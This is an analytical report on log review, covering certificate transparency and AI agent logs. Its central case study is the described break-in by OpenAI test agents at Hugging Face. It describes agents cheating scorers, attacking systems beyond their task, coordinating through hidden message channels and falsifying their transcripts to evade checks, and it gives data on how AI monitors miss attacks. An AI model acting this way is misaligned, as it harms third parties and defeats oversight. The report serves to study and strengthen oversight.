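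Intruders also wiped logs to hide their actions. Mandiant recommends copying log entries to a central store immediately and raising an alarm if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. An append-only log would make wiping easier to detect. But the stealthiest intruders preferred network equipment and virtualisation servers that ordinary security software does not cover, so there were often few logs to tamper with.

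Mandiant's advice shows how hard it is to decide which alerts to ignore. Groups that specialise in breaking in now often pass their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time to hand over access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore tells security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, which would add to the workload of teams that already get too many alerts. To reduce the noise, it suggests that companies list their approved software tools so that anything else stands out. Ayer's list of approved releases works on the same principle.

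### Missing entries at two certificate authorities

CAs also keep private audit logs of how they checked each applicant and issued each certificate. Two CAs recently found gaps in their logs in very different ways.

On 1 and 2 April 2026, the certificate authority Certainly tested how many certificates its systems could issue. At 280 to 360 certificates a second, the channel that carried entries to the audit log overflowed, so 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their entries, according to Certainly's *Missing audit log entries for certificates issued during capacity testing* (2026). All but one were test certificates.

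Certainly found the gap during its annual audit under WebTrust, a set of audit standards for CAs. By then all the affected certificates, which were valid for 30 days, had expired, so Certainly had none left to revoke. In its preliminary report, Certainly promises a way to monitor for missing entries, which suggests that it had none before. A hash chain would not have revealed the problem, because the entries were lost before they reached the log.

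Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, found a much smaller gap much sooner. Its *Missing authorization audit log entry for certificate issuance* (2025) describes a program that compares two sets of the CA's records. On 25 July 2025, the program reported one missing entry for a certificate that the CA had issued just under three days earlier. An engineer confirmed the gap 16 minutes later, and the CA revoked the certificate that evening. The software fault that caused the missing entry was more than five years old, but the program had been comparing the records all along, so the CA could say that the fault had never caused a missing entry before.

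Staff at Chrome's root program asked whether the comparison could be almost immediate. Google Trust Services shortened the delay to about 24 hours but refused to go much further. Entries take time to travel between systems, so a faster comparison would report late entries as missing, and the false alarms would wear out the staff who check them. Google Trust Services also changed its software so that it cannot issue a certificate until it has recorded the approval.

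Google Trust Services noted that no outsider could have found its gap, because the comparison requires internal records. Outsiders must rely on the CA or its auditors to make it. Auditors sometimes examine how well a CA reads its own logs, and SwissSign's auditors recently recommended that it improve its review process.

### What makes a log likely to be read well

Both CAs had reason to care about their logs, because industry rules required them to keep complete records and root programs could punish them. The main difference was that Google Trust Services had turned "complete" into a test that a program could run every day. The incentives were evidently not enough at Certainly, where nobody was checking the log against a precise criterion.

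A precise question is also not enough if nobody has a reason to ask it. Anyone could have compared the boltdb-go entry with the code on GitHub, but the module's only owner was the attacker, who had no reason to. Ayer's feed works for modules with an honest author, and Signal's check works for keys with an honest user. When an entry has no honest owner, someone else has to check it on everyone's behalf, such as Socket, which sells security tools and has a commercial reason to find malware.

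A good definition of what to expect helps keep false alarms rare. Ayer's feed can stay empty because the author has said exactly which releases to expect. But even an exact rule can produce false alarms if it runs too early, as Google Trust Services recognised. An exact check is also much less useful if the user sees only a vague message, as in Signal.

The AI scanners from Socket and StepSecurity are a partial exception, because they had no list of approved releases and looked for code that behaved suspiciously. They succeeded because they could examine the software itself, and malware contains instructions that a scanner can recognise. The companies published these successes but not how many false alarms the scanners raised or how much malware they missed. Somebody chose to write about each of these cases, so they suggest what helps but cannot show how much each feature matters.

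The people with the strongest reason to read private logs often have no access to them. Hicks gives the example of Horizon, the accounting system behind one of the largest miscarriages of justice in the UK. The Post Office prosecuted branch managers for shortfalls that Horizon reported, while the records of the system's known errors belonged to the organisations that ran it.

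## Who reads agent logs today, and what have they found?

Most agent logs are private, so the best evidence about who reads them comes from incidents that became public. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with help from an AI program that sorts through its security records. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' actions and written reasoning, but learned that they were the attackers only when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials.

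### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, took credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the only customer-facing data affected were five datasets with solutions to two hacking tests for AI.

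Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry, the records that its servers and networks produce automatically. In this case, the attempt that worked was hidden among thousands that failed, and no single event revealed the agents. The alarm came from combining several signals. In a later post-mortem quoted by Constellation Research, the company describes having to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agents kept trying new routes.

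The alarm probably came too late to stop the agents from taking control. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the agents went from a first foothold to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face says only that it detected the weekend attack during the following week. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

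### Reading 17,600 actions

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. It counted more than 17,000 recorded events in July and 17,600 actions in the post-mortem. Brian Kuan, who wrote a logging tool for agents, says in Help Net Security's article about the tool, *Halo-record*, that the actions took place over five days.

That is about 2.4 actions a minute, day and night. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would have needed twelve days without a break. That is about 37 eight-hour working days. The investigators also had to put the events in order, decode the commands, list the credentials that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company called doing this by hand "impractical".

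Hugging Face had its own AI agents analyze the log, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models hosted by their providers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. It now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. Hugging Face did not explain in its July disclosure how staff checked the agents' conclusions.

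The log also had gaps. According to Kuan, Hugging Face acknowledges in its write-up that it could retrieve only some of the agents' logs. Kuan has an interest in pointing this out, because he hopes to earn money from a service that vouches for agent logs. But the July disclosure fits his account, since it mentions tens of thousands of automated actions and only about 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could not have closed the gaps by keeping a better agent log, because the agents belonged to someone else.

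### What OpenAI had on record

OpenAI ran the agents and could see much more. Willison's timeline, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, shows how long the company took to connect its agents with the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An OpenAI agent with an impossible task discovers that it can leave files on an internal service |
| Following days | Agents start leaving messages for one another there |
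| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the service, and OpenAI deletes the messages and revokes stolen credentials |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, and OpenAI asks whether the attack affected OpenAI too |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own systems and links it to its hacking tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, hears that it already has, and realises that its own agents were responsible |

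The agents had been exchanging messages for about seven weeks when OpenAI deleted them on 4 July, apparently because the service had failed and not because anyone had been reading the messages. Any monitoring OpenAI had on these agents did not lead it to discover the attack on Hugging Face before Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its servers but did not know whose agents had done it. OpenAI could have found out from its agents' transcripts, but it had launched tens of thousands of agents and had little reason to search the transcripts for Hugging Face's name. Hugging Face would have known to search for its own name, as a site owner searches crt.sh for their own domain, but it had no access to the transcripts.

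### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders read some of the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes work by two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free AI model use.

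The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how this program worked. Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from its own records, which did not contain the agents' reasoning.

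Three people could not read so much in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". The $400,000 comes to roughly $300 per transcript, though some of the money also paid for experiments.

The investigators had some problems reading the logs. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agent that usually used the name was a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators' program for sorting messages could not reliably distinguish two kinds of cheating, so they merged the categories. After they told OpenAI that their set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set, but a small part of the agents' activity was still missing.

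Agents had falsified passages, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to evade. An append-only log would have preserved the false passages unchanged.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's own inquiry. The outsiders could therefore work out what the agents had done, but they had no mandate to ask why OpenAI took until 20 July to find out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI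 released its own 37-page post-mortem on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report. METR had not seen OpenAI's post-mortem beforehand and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report points out. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions.

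METR thinks a thorough investigation needs broad access, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also wants investigators to search the training data automatically for similar incidents. At OpenAI, such a search might have shown how common this behaviour had been since May, but the earlier training incidents were out of scope.

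### Automated readers

Hugging Face and METR used AI to read the records because people could not keep up with them. Developers also use AI to watch agents while they work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them. The reviewer can trigger an automatic block or pass the case to a person.

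Outsiders have found weaknesses in the monitors of two leading developers. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, after a three-week test by one person from METR and one from Redwood. These tests show that a skilled person can find faults in such a system within weeks, but not how often agents have evaded it in ordinary work.

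*UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports an AISI study in which a retired monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23% in harder ones. A good score in a standard test may therefore be a poor predictor of how a monitor would perform against an agent trying to avoid it. A miss rate also doesn't count false alarms, which determine how much work a monitor creates for staff. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits "are poorly understood".

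In August 2026 AISI, which itself studies how to monitor AI, reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. This happened in a small number of runs with internet access. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes it made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, a review of how it designs evaluations, and real-time monitoring of each run.

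Agent logs also need protection. METR argued in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore treat the tools that show what agents are doing as critical to security.

### Models that are harder to monitor

AISI had already warned in May 2026 that oversight of AI might get harder. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities. They expected the foundations of oversight to erode without effective intervention.

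On 2 December AISI announced that its pre-release tests of advanced models indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The research behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability can decline even if every log entry is present and unaltered. A decline would seriously hamper investigations like METR's, which relied on the agents' written reasoning to explain why they had joined the attack.

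### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. When they reviewed a company's safety work, they depended on what the company chose to show them. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, another organisation that evaluates AI models, wants outsiders to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It points out that some risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. For example, an outsider who receives only the finished model cannot check whether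 the company's monitors cover every place where it uses agents.

The two largest American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have both moved in this direction. But Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported on 13 October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove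 certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The first test of these terms came within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

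That assessment was not about agent logs, but the same limits could apply to what METR finds in them. The public would then get the evaluator's verdict and a list of gaps, and would have to trust the evaluator for the rest. By contrast, when Fina gave its account of the certificates for 1.1.1.1, strangers could search the certificate logs and find more faulty certificates.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would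 grant.

Apollo's part of the pilot comes closest to reading the logs of agents at work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including while OpenAI's own staff are using them. They will also examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under, so readers should at least learn what the team could not see.

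Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task for Transluce, which also makes a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. In a six-week review, it will judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture whether a model deceives or manipulates people or games its tasks. The review could improve these evaluations, but it does not involve searching agents' everyday records for misconduct.

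The companies have some reason to be careful about what they hand over. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several developers' transcripts would be an attractive target.

### Users, customers, insurers and governments

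The person who gives an agent a task is well placed to notice when it does something else, but needs a usable record to do so. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's actions to whoever authorised them, limit the agent to what that person delegated, and contest the result afterwards. In their review of 89 sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. The agents in the July attack had no ordinary user because OpenAI had started them itself.

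Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check the recent activity on their accounts, but only after the break-in was over. These users were possible victims and had no connection with the agents.

Business customers have begun to ask for evidence. According to Help Net Security, when a customer's security team asks what a supplier's agent did with the customer's data, the supplier usually replies with a paragraph it wrote about itself. Kuan's tool, halo-record, gives the customer a hash-chained log that anyone can check without the supplier's permission. He says suppliers adopt it because it "closes deals". But the tool is new, and Kuan describes its users as mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. Like Sharif's format, halo-record keeps raw data out of the log, so a customer may be unable to tell whether a particular action was acceptable.

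Kuan also says that insurers are "starting to ask the same questions" about tamper-evident logs. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and asking about a log on an insurance form is not the same as reading it. An insurer that asks only whether a log exists would reward companies for keeping one, whether or not anybody at the company reads it.

Governments so far seem to rely largely on others to read agent logs. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement. The EU AI Act's duty to hand over logs on request does not apply yet. In the United States, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the July attack. METR had read the transcripts, but OpenAI had been able to redact METR's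 public report.

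## Does the certificate experience carry over to agents?

The certificate experience carries over only partly. CT works because browsers refuse unlogged certificates, anyone can read the logs, domain owners know what they ordered, and root programs can punish a CA. Agents mostly lack these conditions. But agent logs have two advantages. AI models can interpret entries that an ordinary program could not, and the company that runs an agent usually knows what task it set.

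| Condition | Website certificates | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who refuses an unlogged event? | The major browsers | Nobody in general, though gateways and outside services could |
| Can outsiders read the log? | Yes, anyone can | Rarely, and usually on the company's terms |
| Can a reader judge one entry alone? | Often for technical faults, seldom for rogue certificates | Sometimes, but not when the harm is spread over many permitted steps |
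| Who knows which events had approval? | The domain's owner | The user, the deployer and the people affected may each know part |
| Who has a stake in looking? | Domain owners, browser makers, rival CAs, sellers of monitoring | Deployers, who may also prefer to find nothing, and customers, who lack access |
| Who can punish? | Root programs | No single body with power over most deployers |

### Who could refuse an unlogged action?

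Agents can use other systems without passing a check comparable to the browser's. Surapani and colleagues found research systems that check an agent's calls before they run, but no standard or compliance rule that requires an independent check of every call in every framework.

Hood's draft comes closest in form to the browser's rule. It requires a service that relies on the log to check that an agent's identity document is in it before granting the agent any authority. But this log records agents' identities, not their actions.

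A gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, could enforce logging of the agent's actions. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes one for coding agents. The gateway adds an authorisation record to a signed hash chain before it runs an approved operation. If it cannot write that record, the operation does not run. After the operation runs, the gateway writes a second record with the result. If this second write fails, the gateway reports the failure but cannot undo the operation.

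Such a gateway would have put an entry for the deletion in the hosting company's log, provided the agent had no other route to the files. It would not have stopped a deletion that its rules allowed. The hosting company would also own the gateway and could switch it off, whereas a CA cannot switch off the check in other people's browsers.

The specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires gateways to issue signed receipts for the actions they allow, refuse or postpone. Each receipt names the person the agent acts for, the agent, the rule that applied and anyone who approved the action. Receipts for refusals are useful because an agent that is repeatedly refused may be looking for a way around its limits.

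The services that agents call could keep a more independent record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what it saw the agent do, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public append-only log. The agent and the company running it cannot forge receipts because they do not have the service's key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and each one took up 467 bytes, so a million would need less than eight minutes of processor time and about half a gigabyte of storage.

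The obstacle is adoption, because services gain nothing by issuing receipts. Figuera puts adoption at zero. Receipts would also leave gaps. An agent that deletes files on its operator's own server calls no outside service, so nobody would sign a receipt. If a log returns only ten of twenty valid receipts, the owner cannot tell that any are missing.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents a prototype for messages between agents at different organisations. A policy can require a receipt signed by the receiving side. If that receipt is missing, the checking program does not treat the message as received, even if the message is in the log. In a dispute over a payment instruction sent to a bank, the log alone would show that the sender had recorded the instruction, but not that the bank had accepted it.

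To match the browser's rule, a service would have to reject any call that came without proof of logging, rather than issue a receipt after the action. CAs had little reason to log until Chrome required it, at first only for EV certificates. A bank could likewise start by requiring proof only for large payments. But a few browser makers control how most people reach the web, while agents call a great many services, and a service that imposed the rule alone might lose customers to its rivals. The rule is therefore most likely to work at services that deployers cannot easily avoid, such as payment networks and large cloud platforms.

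### Who could recognise misconduct?

Some entries in an agent's log are as easy to judge as a badly formatted certificate. A program can flag an entry if the agent pays more than its limit or calls a tool that its rules forbid. Other harms consist of steps that are each allowed. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions may copy the whole customer database in a day by looking up one customer at a time.

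Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent uses in total, relative to its task. *FactGate* (2026) describes a prototype gateway to a company's data that tries to do this. It keeps a running total of what an agent has seen during a task and withholds results that would exceed the task's budget. Its signed receipts record the accounting without revealing the data. A budget would stop the agent from copying the whole database, but it cannot show whether the agent used a permitted amount of data for the wrong purpose.

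A reader also needs to know what someone approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how a company could keep something like Cloudflare's list of certificate orders for its agent. In its example, an invented firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Zhao turns this claim into a rule that a program can check. For each email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a separate authorisation server must hold an earlier approval from a signed-in person. The approval must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment. The firm's mail gateway supplies an independent list of the emails.

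One email in the example was confirmed in the agent's chat window but has no approval on the server. That email breaks the rule, although anyone reading only the agent's log would have seen that somebody clicked "yes". For another email, the firm has lost that hour's server log. Zhao classes that email as undecidable, because losing the log does not mean there was no approval.

Even a genuine approval may mean little. Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature can prove who held the key, but not that the person understood and intended the particular result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, cites a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option. The people they advised chose that option 86% of the time.

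### Who wants to look, and who can punish?

A domain's owner is the likely victim of a rogue certificate, so it has a strong reason to expose one. A deployer has a similar reason to check the logs when its agent pays the wrong supplier. But when the agent harms somebody else, the deployer may have to compensate them for any harm it discovers, so it has less reason to read the logs.

Deployers notice some misconduct. Alshammari and Bahsi cite a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions at least occasionally, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent's behaviour. These figures do not show whether the organisations found the problems in a log or told anyone outside.

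Treitz and Künnemann treat punishment as outside the CT protocol. Root programs punish certificate authorities, but agents have no equivalent. A deployer can stop a misbehaving agent within minutes, much faster than Chrome and Mozilla could remove Symantec, but this does not penalise the company that gave the agent too much access. Customers, insurers, regulators and courts can impose penalties, but each has power over only some deployers and usually has to hear of the misconduct from someone else.

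### Why agent logs might get better readers

Certificate monitors already process millions of entries a day, but they mostly match names and check formats. An AI model can compare a command with the task the agent received and explain what looks wrong. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's published figures that the company's AI monitors read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform and flag about 100,000 of them.

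Automated readers can also be fast. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. By contrast, the operators of jabber.ru took six months to find the first rogue certificate for their domain. However, the OpenAI agent kept running for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, which limited the benefit of detecting the problem quickly.

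The other advantage is that the deployer has the agent's instructions, its permissions and often the conversation that led to the task. This information helps only if the log's reader has it in a usable form. A spoken instruction not to touch a folder will not be in the log, and an AI reader that receives only the agent's commands cannot identify the folder as off limits.

### Why agent logs might get worse readers

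The secrecy of most agent logs is the hardest problem to solve. A deployer could give each customer the entries about that customer's data and give outside evaluators access to the logs. Neither would replace the strangers who noticed Symantec's and Fina's certificates without anyone's permission, because a company that chooses its readers is unlikely to choose everyone who would have found a problem.

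Many entries are also ambiguous. Rules like Zhao's remove the ambiguity for actions people can specify in advance, such as emails and payments. But companies use agents largely to avoid spelling out every step, so some of what an agent does will always need judgement.

The software that runs an agent usually also writes the only record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them the only writer was the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers made one harness leave out or invent part of its record in 28 runs, and a hash chain over the record still verified every time. Another harness, SWE-agent, lost material without any interference. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it rejected a reply from the model and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

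Careful reading did not make up for this. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to different readers.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Original records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

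The wording of the question mattered too. In 14 of the records, the harness had inserted a sentence that the agent's model never wrote. When the researchers asked whether the record was faithful, Claude flagged all 14, but also wrongly flagged 5 of 13 faithful ones. When they asked only what had happened, it repeated the false sentence as the agent's own report every time.

Dai and colleagues' remedy was a second record, which their test environment kept outside the harness. A program looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two records. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Adding an independently written record is therefore a better remedy for self-written logs than finding a more capable reader. But the comparison can't detect misconduct that both records describe accurately, such as the agent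 deleting a forbidden folder.

An AI reader may also miss the same things as the agent, especially if one company trained both models. Using another company's model might help, but Dai and colleagues found that models from three companies all overestimated how much independent support their evidence had, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Checks that need no judgement, such as comparing two records, avoid this problem. For everything else, a deployer would have to test how often its AI reader misses the same things as its agents.

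### The chain from an action to a response

Several steps must succeed before a log entry leads to a response. The last column shows, for each step, a case in which it failed.

| Step | What has to happen | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The log receives an accurate entry | SWE-agent's missing replies |
| Accessible | Someone able to judge the entry can open it | Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's transcripts |
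| Read | A person or program examines it in time | Nobody at jabber.ru was watching the certificate logs |
| Recognised | The reader sees that it is misconduct | A retired AI monitor missed up to 23% of attacks in AISI's harder tests |
| Reported | The finding reaches someone who can act on it | Cloudflare misjudged two correct reports about Fina |
| Acted on | That person stops or repairs the harm | Eleven CAs kept issuing certificates that they knew some browsers would reject |

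The chance of a response is the product of six conditional probabilities:

P(response) = P(recorded) × P(accessible | recorded) × P(read | accessible) × P(recognised | read) × P(reported | recognised) × P(acted on | reported)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded, so the formula does not assume the steps are independent.

Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of a response is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The chance of detection in the strict sense, meaning that the finding reaches someone able to act in time, is about 59%. For a 90% chance of a response, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

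One weak step can keep the chance of a response low even when the others are strong. If people or programs read only 10% of the entries and every other step stays at 90%, the chance falls to about 6%. Even with a tamper-evident log and the other five steps perfect, it could not exceed 10%.

Averages can also mislead. A company might find that its log records 99% of ordinary actions, but an agent trying to hide something will look for the other 1%. The relevant probabilities are those for misconduct, which are probably lower than those for routine work.

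### What false alarms cost

A reader that flags too much can weaken the rest of the chain, because people have to check the flags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete a million sessions, 100 of which involve serious misconduct, and an automated reader catches 90% of those. The number of flags people must check then depends on how often the reader flags harmless sessions.

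| | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Total flags | 10,089 | about 190 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Review time at 20 minutes a flag | 3,363 hours | about 63 hours |

If the million sessions come from one week, the reader with 1% false alarms creates enough work for about 84 full-time reviewers, while the one with 0.01% needs fewer than two. Both catch the same 90 harmful sessions. But at the 1% rate, a reviewer would see about 111 harmless sessions for each harmful one and might soon stop paying attention, as Cloudflare's customers did with their certificate alerts.

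A second automated reader could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Suppose it checks the 10,089 flags and confirms 90% of those on harmful sessions and 1% of those on harmless ones. About 181 flags would remain, which would take about 60 hours to review, and the number of harmful sessions caught would fall from 90 to 81. If the second reader made the same mistakes as the first, all 10,089 flags would remain.

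Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which is between the two rates in the table. Reviewing 100,000 flags a week at 20 minutes each would take more than 800 full-time reviewers. Instead, AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people review about 50. If those were chosen at random, each flag would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Human review therefore depends heavily on the quality of the filtering, and Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate either the summaries or the human review.

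By one calculation, people at Anthropic see at most about one transcript in a million. At that rate, reviewers at the invented company would see one session, and machines alone would have to catch at least 99 of the 100 harmful ones. OpenAI's figures for its internal coding agents imply that between 10 and 100 sessions in a million go to further review.

Published tests are usually too small to show that a reader's false-alarm rate is low enough. Dai and colleagues' program raised no false alarms on 84 records, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, they would have needed to test about 30,000 unaltered records without a false alarm.

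### What a log would need

Six features would strengthen the weak steps. Each has a price in money or privacy.

An agent's action should not run until the log has accepted an entry for it. The main drawback of this enforced logging is lower reliability, since an agent has to stop whenever its log fails. Stopping is reasonable for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, but excessive for reading a public web page. Enforced logging also creates a large store of sensitive data. Keeping only hashes protects the data but gives readers little to judge. A sensible compromise is to keep the hashes, encrypt the readable details and destroy those details after a fixed period.

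Outside checkpoints require few resources, and a hash of a batch of log entries reveals almost nothing about the entries' contents. But Zhao also proves that checkpoints cannot reveal omissions, so important actions need a second system to record them, such as a mail gateway or a payment service.

Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed for the check and limit who can see them and for how long. The email rule would require only the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the identity of the sending program. Publishing such records would be riskier. Figuera's receipts hide what the agent did, but anyone can see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same authorisation. Outsiders could use this to study a company's suppliers, much as they use the certificate logs to find new websites.

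Each flag needs a named reader who is responsible for it and a deadline that depends on how fast the harm could spread. Anthropic almost always reviews flagged transcripts within a week, which could be far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The deadline should also cover stopping the agent, because in the case that OpenAI's monitor flagged within 15 minutes, nearly all the delay came after the review had begun.

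A surge of flags could make any deadline impossible to meet. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take almost two years, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency. A simple safeguard would be to pause the agents concerned whenever reviews fall behind the deadline. Of the six features, this one intrudes most on privacy, because people read customers' messages and employees' instructions. The company can limit the intrusion by letting reviewers open only flagged sessions and logging what they open.

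**Planted test events.** The company should regularly insert realistic examples of misconduct into the logs and count how many its readers find. Similarly, American airport security projects images of weapons onto X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose results they do not know in advance. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the share of planted flaws that neither machines nor people catch. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

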